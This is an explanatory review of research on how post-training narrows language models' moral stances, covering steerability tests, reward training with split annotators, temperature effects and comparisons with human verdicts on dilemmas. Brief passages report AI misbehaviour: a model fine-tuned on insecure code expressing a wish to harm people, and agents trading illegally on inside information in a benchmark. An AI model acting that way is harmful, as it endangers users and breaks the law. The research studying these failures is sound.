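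A reward model can preserve disagreement if it predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested such models on comparisons that some annotators had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When a model was trained on only one kind of judgment, differences between answers explained 89% or 77% of the variation in scores, depending on the kind. When it was trained on both kinds without labels to distinguish them, the figure fell to 53%. Developers could use a drop like this to find questions on which people apply different standards, before training favors one side.

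### Training towards one side of a value

Dierking and colleagues have run the most detailed experiment on what one-sided post-training does to the side it opposes. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two possible actions. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural difference from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede:

- acceptance of unequal authority
- individual autonomy or duty to a group
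- tolerance of uncertainty
- competition or care
- long-term or short-term benefit
- indulgence or restraint

One question, for example, is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. These are values more than moral verdicts, though duty to a group and deference to authority come close.

The researchers trained a separate copy of each model towards each end of each dimension, twelve copies in all. They kept back every question about work and family, and a third of the others, for testing. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 4 on approved answers. They also trained Llama with RLHF and GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

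At intervals they ran three tests on the questions they had kept back. In the first, they asked each question neutrally and recorded how often the model chose the trained side, which they call its default. In the second, they described one side's principle and told the model to follow it, then did the same for the other side. A question counted as steerable only if the model followed both instructions. In the third, called recognition, they asked which action matched a stated principle and made clear that the model's own preference didn't matter. The model again had to be right for both sides.

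The averages for Llama 3.1 were:

| Stage | Default on the trained side | Steerable questions | Recognised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| After fine-tuning towards one side | 100% | 0.9% | 11% |
| After the repair | 90% | 95% | 94% |

The default moved fully to the trained side, on work and family questions as much as on familiar subjects. The change carried over to free-text answers, although the training used only multiple-choice questions. Another language model rated the free-text answers from 1 to 7, where 7 is wholly on the trained side, and the average rating rose from 4.0 to 6.1.

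Steerability fell sharply, but the fall is easy to misread. A model that always picks the trained action scores zero even though it obeys every instruction to favour that side, because it never obeys the opposite instruction. The decline was much smaller in free-text answers. When the researchers told the models to argue for the side that training opposed, the average score for following that instruction fell from 6.28 to 5.12, where 4 is neutral. On average, the models could still argue for a view they almost never selected from a list.

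### The recognition test and the repair

Dierking and colleagues used the recognition test to distinguish models that can't identify the other side's answer from those that can but won't give it. Recognition and steerability mostly declined together, and models rarely followed both instructions on questions where recognition had failed. The researchers conclude that most of the loss occurs because models can't identify the other side's answer.

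There is a less interesting explanation for part of it. If fine-tuning teaches a model to pick the trained action from any pair, whatever the instructions say, it will fail both tests without having lost any understanding of the other view. The free-text results fit this explanation, since they leave the models no pair to choose from. (It can't be all of it, because steerability in free text did fall somewhat.)

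The researchers repaired the one-sided Llama models by fine-tuning them further on approved answers, using only recognition questions with the correct answers for both sides. Steerability returned within a few updates and ended above its original level, while the models' default answers stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Because steerability returned so quickly, the ability was probably still present in some form. The researchers warn that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may come from practice at a closely related task. Seven of the twelve repaired models also gave less than 20% of their probability to the two answer letters combined. In the other five, which gave the letters at least half, steerability still averaged 95%.

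A second experiment shows that a model can lose steerability while its recognition improves. It used 719 political questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans take opposite sides, drawn from Pew Research Center surveys. Before any further training, Llama 3.1 gave the liberal side's answer to 82% of the test questions. Fine-tuning towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31% but raised recognition from 13% to 33%. The repair worked on these questions too, though less completely, and brought both measures to about 65%.

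### Reward training with disagreeing annotators

The RLHF runs test the effect of disagreement among the people who supply the preferences. Depending on the run, 100%, 75% or 55% of the comparisons in the training data favoured the target side. Each question had only one comparison, so the data contained no divided votes on a single question, and the reward model had to infer the general pattern across questions.

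At the strongest setting, β = 1,000, the default was on the trained side for 92% of questions with unanimous labels, 93% with a 75/25 split and 70% with a 55/45 split. Having a quarter of the labels favor the other side made no visible difference. With unlimited comparisons of each pair, a 75/25 split should produce a reward gap of ln 3, or 1.10, on every question, and at β = 1 that gap would shift an evenly divided model to 75/25. Dierking and colleagues' reward models instead learned which side usually won and preferred it on nearly every question, including new ones.

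The 55/45 reward models had median gaps of 0.01 or less, which the researchers think is why the default shifted less. But at β = 1,000 a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, so small gaps can't be the only reason. These reward models also favoured the minority's side on many questions, where strong optimisation would have pushed the model to that side.

Weaker training changed the original model less. At β = 5, with unanimous labels, the default was on the trained side only 52% of the time, because most models stayed on the side they had favoured before. On the multiple-choice tests, steerability fell faster as β rose. But in free text, it fell during training at every setting and ended lowest at β = 10 and higher at β = 1,000, so a stronger penalty for leaving the starting model didn't reliably preserve steerability. Each setting had only one training run, so it is unclear how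 much the results would vary if training were repeated.

### Adding a target split to the objective

Instead of weakening the reward, developers can add a second penalty for missing a chosen stance split. Dierking and colleagues work out what the best possible model then looks like. Let p(s) be the share that ordinary reward training would give stance s, and t(s) the share the developer wants. The new share is proportional to

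p(s)^(1−α) × t(s)^α, with α = β / (β + η)

A smaller η makes the second penalty stronger. Within each stance, the relative probabilities of different answers are the same as they would be after reward training without this penalty, so the model can still learn to write better arguments for both sides.

The stance that starts at 40% and has a one-point reward advantage gets 93% under ordinary reward training at β = 3. With a target of 40% and η = 1, it gets 59%. As β grows without limit, its share approaches 64% with the target and 100% under the ordinary objective. The target doesn't guarantee an exact match, but it prevents strong optimisation alone from eliminating a view. The penalty depends on each stance's total share, so, unlike with the usual decoding rules, splitting a stance into several wordings with the same reward makes no difference.

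The practical version, stance-distribution matching, uses one language model judge to decide which questions involve the chosen value and another to place each answer on the seven-point scale. In two trial runs, the researchers rewarded one side of one value and set a target for a different value. The divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The default on the rewarded value still moved to the rewarded side, reaching 97% and 91%.

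These trials controlled the average over all the relevant questions, because estimating the split on each question would take many samples. A model could meet such a target by condemning every white lie and permitting every broken promise, so someone who asks about either one would get the same verdict each time. The researchers also haven't tested whether the method keeps models steerable.

### Post-training as the choice of a character

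The persona selection model, proposed by Marks and colleagues, is one explanation for why fine-tuning on questions about travel and hobbies would change a model's answers about work and family. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is, and the network then predicts what else that character would say. Their best-known illustration is a model that learns to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests and then also expresses a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when users in the training examples ask for insecure code, because writing it on request isn't evidence of bad character.

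In its strictest form, this account treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating over the authors the base model can imitate. Suppose 60% of a corpus's authors condemn white lies, and an author in that group is three times as likely as one outside it to write the typical example answer. If the examples are independent, ten of them raise the group's weight from 60% to 99.999%, even if none mentions lying. This would explain how a little training on unrelated subjects could determine a model's answer to a moral question. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form somewhat too strong for the evidence.

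The steerability results are harder to explain if fine-tuning only selects a character. An author who has settled on one character can still say what another would think, so selecting one shouldn't make the model worse at recognizing other characters' views. The loss of steerability seems more likely to come from a tendency to pick one kind of option, added to whatever the model has learned about character.

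If post-training mainly selects a character, the other authors' views should still be in the network. Marks and colleagues report that post-trained models write much like base models when the text isn't formatted as a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming notebook and completed the file. But the Assistant's preferences can show up even outside its own turns. In one test, a user's message promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a request to help poison a city's water if tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In many versions of this test, its base model gave the two outcomes about equal probability. So a researcher who wants to recover the corpus's split from a post-trained model can't rely on leaving out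 the chat format.

### The case for narrowing on purpose

Developers want much of this narrowing. Dierking and colleagues describe it as the intended effect of post-training, which should make good behaviour reliable and bad behaviour rare. Web text contains plenty of contempt and cruelty. An assistant that defended cruelty in 3% of its answers because 3% of the relevant texts did would reflect its training data accurately but endanger its users. Advice should also be consistent, so that two people who ask about the same lie don't get opposite verdicts because of random sampling.

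The account by Marks and colleagues adds a reason to aim for a coherent character. If the model predicts what the Assistant would say, developers can better anticipate its behaviour in new situations when the examples all suggest the same decent person rather than several different people.

These arguments are strongest for views that almost everyone rejects. They are weaker for a question that divides people 60/40, where narrowing favours whichever side the annotators or the developer prefer. Dierking and colleagues accept a narrow default as a fallback, provided the model adapts once it learns more about the user. An assistant might suggest a recipe with meat, then switch when the user mentions being vegan. This works for people who know what to ask for, but not for someone who only asks whether a lie was wrong, because the question gives the model nothing to adapt to.

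## Moral dilemmas put to chat models at different temperatures

Post-training can leave a chat model with almost any split between opposing stances on a moral dilemma. Researchers measure a particular model's split by giving it the same dilemma many times and counting how often it reaches each verdict.

### Sixteen hundred dilemmas from Reddit

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* has the most useful comparison with people, because it collects many human verdicts on each dilemma. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers gathered 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024, had GPT-4o-mini retell each one in neutral language, and kept the 1,618 that GPT-4o-mini no longer recognised as forum posts. Together these have 51,776 human verdicts, or about 32 each. The retelling also reduced the models' tendency to side with the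 narrator, which they showed on the original posts even when more than 90% of commenters didn't take the narrator's side.

The researchers asked each of ten models whether the main actor's behaviour was acceptable, as many times as people had answered. The gap is the difference between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that called it acceptable. If 60% of people and 90% of a model's answers do so, the gap is 0.30. Here are the average gaps for some of the models:

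| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Pooled answers from all the models | 0.29 | 0.22 |

All ten models came closer to people at temperature 1, by 0.03 to 0.12, but the gaps were still large. The dilemmas range fairly evenly from 50/50 splits to unanimity, so tossing a coin for each verdict would give an average gap of about 0.25, as would always giving the majority's verdict. GPT-4o-mini at temperature 1 did no better than either method.

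At temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same verdict every time, GPT-4o-mini's gap of 0.34 means it often took the side most commenters rejected. If those errors were equally common at every level of agreement among commenters, it did so on about 18% of the dilemmas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so on about 32%. This probably explains part of the improvement at temperature 1, because when a model favours the side most commenters rejected, any randomness moves its split of verdicts closer to the commenters', whether or not that randomness reflects a minority view the model has kept.

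The models matched people well where at least 90% of commenters agreed. Where the majority was 50% to 60%, the gap between the models' split of verdicts and the commenters' was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the pooled answers. Tossing a coin 32 times per dilemma would have given a gap of about 0.08. Giving the same verdict every time would have given a gap of at least 0.40, so the GPT models must have varied their answers to some of these dilemmas, but not nearly enough to match the commenters.

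An earlier version of *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* adds that the models usually settled on "acceptable" in these divided cases. It isn't clear whether that was the majority's view, because the earlier version reports that 63% of the comments cleared the narrator, while the later one reports that 63% blamed the narrator. So the models may have exaggerated the majority's view or simply been lenient.

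The models' explanations also drew on a narrower range of values than people's. The researchers sorted the values in each explanation into 60 kinds, such as autonomy, care and loyalty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while people's ten most common made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values were in both top tens. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

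The difference was smaller within a single dilemma. Normalised entropy averaged 0.46 for the models and 0.57 for people, on a scale where 0 means every explanation cites the same value and 1 means all 60 values are equally common. Much of people's variety therefore seems to come from citing different values for different dilemmas.

### How often the verdict changes

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used later posts from the same forum and let models assign blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or decline to give a verdict. They drew 15 verdicts from each of four models on 200 dilemmas and calculated the normalised entropy over the five options. It averaged 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

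If every dilemma had the same two-way split, an entropy of 0.043 would mean about 99/1 and 0.157 about 93/7. In practice, most dilemmas probably got one verdict every time and a few got several. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which makes the most likely verdict even more likely. At that setting, a 93/7 split could come from a model whose own probabilities were 74/26. The models' own probabilities were therefore less lopsided than their verdicts suggest. But a model with a 60/40 split on every dilemma would have had an entropy of 0.36 at a temperature of 0.4, more than twice DeepSeek V3's figure.

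Changing the prompt altered verdicts more often than repeating it did. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva repeated the same prompt, the models gave inconsistent verdicts on 4% to 13% of dilemmas. Retelling a dilemma from a different point of view changed 24% of verdicts, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 23%.

The largest change, 55%, came from presenting the dilemma with no instructions and having another model classify the free-form reply. About a fifth of these replies gave no verdict, and the share that blamed only the narrator fell from 38% to 9%. A forced choice can therefore make a chat model look much more judgmental than it is in ordinary conversation.

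Recent models seem more decided than older ones on dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 such dilemmas, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They sampled 60 answers per dilemma at temperature 1, using three question formats and both orders of the options. The median probability of breaking the rule was below 50% for 19 of the models, whereas an earlier study had found many models close to 50%. Newer models from most developers also kept to the rules more firmly than older ones.

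Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas. They classed each set of answers as mostly following the rule, mostly breaking it, or roughly even. Of the six models they single out, GPT-4o-mini matched the human category most often, on 65% of the dilemmas, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 50%. The comparison is rough because each person saw only one of four versions of a dilemma, leaving about 33 people per version.

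Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as agents that had to act or hold back. In one scenario, a customer asks a financial company's agent about its data policy, and the agent can either answer directly or send a link. Six of the nine models answered directly about half the time. Libert and colleagues describe this as the same prompt producing opposite verdicts, but the figures are averages over five paraphrases. A model that always answered directly under some paraphrases and never under others could also average about half, and paraphrasing did shift some results by up to 99 percentage points.

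### Who gets the kidney

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 scenarios that earlier researchers had put to people. Each describes two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and the model chooses which should receive the only available kidney. Dickerson and colleagues ran each model through the scenarios 60 times at temperature 1, keeping its previous answers in the context.

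People chose the less popular patient 17.3% of the time on average. The models picked their own less common choice between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time. (The main table lists 3.0% for GPT-4o, but the model's scenario-by-scenario results imply only about 0.1%.) These percentages measure how varied the choices were, not whether the models agreed with people.

The models and people mostly agreed when the patients differed only in age or drinking. In a second set of scenarios, designed to divide people, most models consistently chose the patient that only a minority of people chose. For example, people let a patient's dependents or drinking habits outweigh a record of serious crimes, but the models often did not. A model's consistency on a divisive question therefore doesn't show that it shares the majority view.

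Respondents could also choose to flip a coin, which would let a model show indecision in a single answer. People chose this option fairly regularly across the scenarios, but most models hardly ever did. Rewording it as "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

### What changing the temperature does

In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) asked 15 models to answer a 30-question moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, while playing each of 100 characters. They define robustness as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to a question, and susceptibility as how much a model's average answer varies between characters.

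At a temperature of 0.1, the standard deviation of repeated answers was about 0.01 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.30 for the least robust models. Changing the character had a much larger effect, from 0.66 to 1.04 points depending on the model. But a temperature of 0.1 turns even a 60/40 split between two answers into 98/2, so consistent answers at that setting don't show that a model has lost the other view.

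For five OpenAI models, Costa and colleagues used the probabilities the models assigned to each rating to calculate results at other temperatures. Robustness fell quickly as the temperature rose, while susceptibility changed only moderately. Temperature therefore affected the scatter in each character's answers more than the differences between characters. The models' robustness ranking stayed the same.

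Across all 15 models, differences between developers accounted for about 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale). Costa and colleagues conclude that post-training mainly determines robustness. That is plausible, but developers also use different pretraining data, and the study included only two or three models from most of them.

Temperature can have a much larger effect on an agent that writes at length before it acts. Libert and colleagues used an existing test in which an agent can trade illegally on inside information. They ran seven models 300 times at each temperature from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. DeepSeek V3.1 traded illegally in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Mistral Small did so in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often as the temperature rose. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B stayed near zero at every temperature.

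DeepSeek's jump probably happened because an early choice of words can commit the agent to a plan. At temperature 0, the most likely opening usually led to a lawful decision, but slightly less likely openings often led to the trade. The three models near zero apparently had few such openings, so raising the temperature to 1 changed almost nothing. A single low-temperature test can't distinguish these two situations.

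Even at a temperature of 2, GPT-4o chose the same patient in all ten runs on 12 of the 14 kidney scenarios. When the models could choose to flip a coin, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did so almost every time at that temperature, but they also often produced gibberish. The researchers resampled until they got a clear decision, so the shift to coin flips may come from the same breakdown that produced the gibberish. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced no usable responses at temperature 2.

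On the same two scenarios, six of the nine models in that experiment preferred one patient at temperature 0, the other at 1, and the first again at 2, almost unanimously each time. Temperature probably didn't cause these reversals, because it can't by itself change which of two one-word verdicts has the higher probability. A difference in how the researchers presented or recorded those patients seems more likely.

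### Why a higher temperature restores little

Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 only stops decoding from hiding a minority view. Bringing back a view that post-training has made rare would require a temperature above 1, which can produce gibberish and has two other problems.

Temperature can't change which of two verdicts is more likely, so it can't restore a majority view that training has turned into a minority one. Suppose 60% of people call a lie wrong, but a post-trained model does so only 5% of the time at a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature to 2 would increase that to 19%, and no temperature could take it past 50%.

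The same temperature also applies to every question. If a model splits 98/2 on two questions, but people split 60/40 on the first and 98/2 on the second, any temperature that corrects the first answer will make the second wrong by the same amount. The model's probabilities are the same for both questions, so they can't be used to tell which answer needs correcting.

Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested whether adjusting the temperature could make chat models produce a specified distribution. They asked 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters for one random number at a time, for instance from a bell curve with a given mean. No temperature made the original models' answers both as valid and as accurately spread as further training did. Even when they picked the best temperature for each prompt after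 seeing the results, only the smallest model beat its retrained versions.

The retraining used either ordinary cross-entropy on numbers drawn from the target distribution or forward KL against the distribution itself. Both methods typically reduced the error to between a half and a quarter of its original size, even for kinds of distribution that the models hadn't seen in training. Retraining also spread probability across more answers to requests such as naming a random city. On such requests, fewer than four first tokens covered 90% of Qwen3 14B's probability before retraining, compared with 194 or 536 afterwards, depending on the method. However, many models got worse at arithmetic, and the study included no moral questions.

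Like Spectrum Tuning, this retraining restored some variety to models' answers by training them on varied answers. The kidney study had a similar result when Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 human decisions. Qwen3 14B's accuracy at predicting people's choices rose from 58% to 77%, and models that had never chosen the coin began to use it. However, more than 60% of their coin flips were on cases where the person had made a definite choice.

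Changing the context can also narrow the gap without any training. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, researchers gave a model a different set of moral priorities each time they asked, drawn from the values people raise on that topic. The average gap fell from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the dilemmas that divided people most. On 300 new dilemmas, it fell from 24 points to 11. Giving the model a random age and gender instead did not help, so the improvement seems to come from supplying moral reasons.

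The 5-point figure looks too good, because with about 32 answers per dilemma, even a model with exactly the right probabilities would miss by about 7 points on an even split by chance. The overall improvement is large enough to hold despite this doubt.

### Comparing one model with many people

One objection to all these comparisons is that there is no reason one model's random variation should match the differences between thousands of people. A person asked sixty times about the same white lie would probably give the same verdict nearly every time, and nobody would call that person overconfident for failing to reproduce the public's disagreement.

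Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are asking whether the answers from a system that many people consult match those a population would give, not treating the model as a population. This matters because a hundred hospitals that follow the same model on who should get a kidney will probably all make the same choice. If they asked their own staff instead, their decisions would reflect some of the disagreement among doctors.

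There is good reason to worry about uniform verdicts, but that doesn't make random ones desirable. Libert and colleagues count unpredictable verdicts as a failure. Their decisiveness score is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), where p is the rate of one verdict. A model that perfectly reproduced a 60/40 public split would score only 0.04 out of 1, though it would be close to ideal by the measure in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*.

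Unlike random draws, people also disagree consistently, so someone who favours younger patients in one case will tend to do so in the next. Dickerson and colleagues tested whether models could pick up such a pattern by showing them 20 of a person's decisions and asking them to predict the next 20. GPT-4o's accuracy fell slightly, from 60.5% to 57.2%, while a simple decision tree fitted to the same 20 examples reached 76.6%. A model could therefore match the overall split on every question without representing any individual's pattern of decisions.

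The objection is much weaker against tests of base models, because they are trained to match texts by many authors. A chat model is closer to a single speaker, so the lack of variety in its answers is weak evidence about what pretraining preserved.

A chat model could also describe the disagreement in a single answer, so that the verdict a reader gets doesn't depend on chance. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested this by combining several sets of moral priorities into one explanation. A hundred people each compared these explanations with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the combined explanations as better at reflecting several reasonable views (4.46 versus 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and about equally clear, but preferred them only 51.6% of the time. The paper reports this preference as statistically significant, although a margin that small in 500 comparisons could easily be chance.
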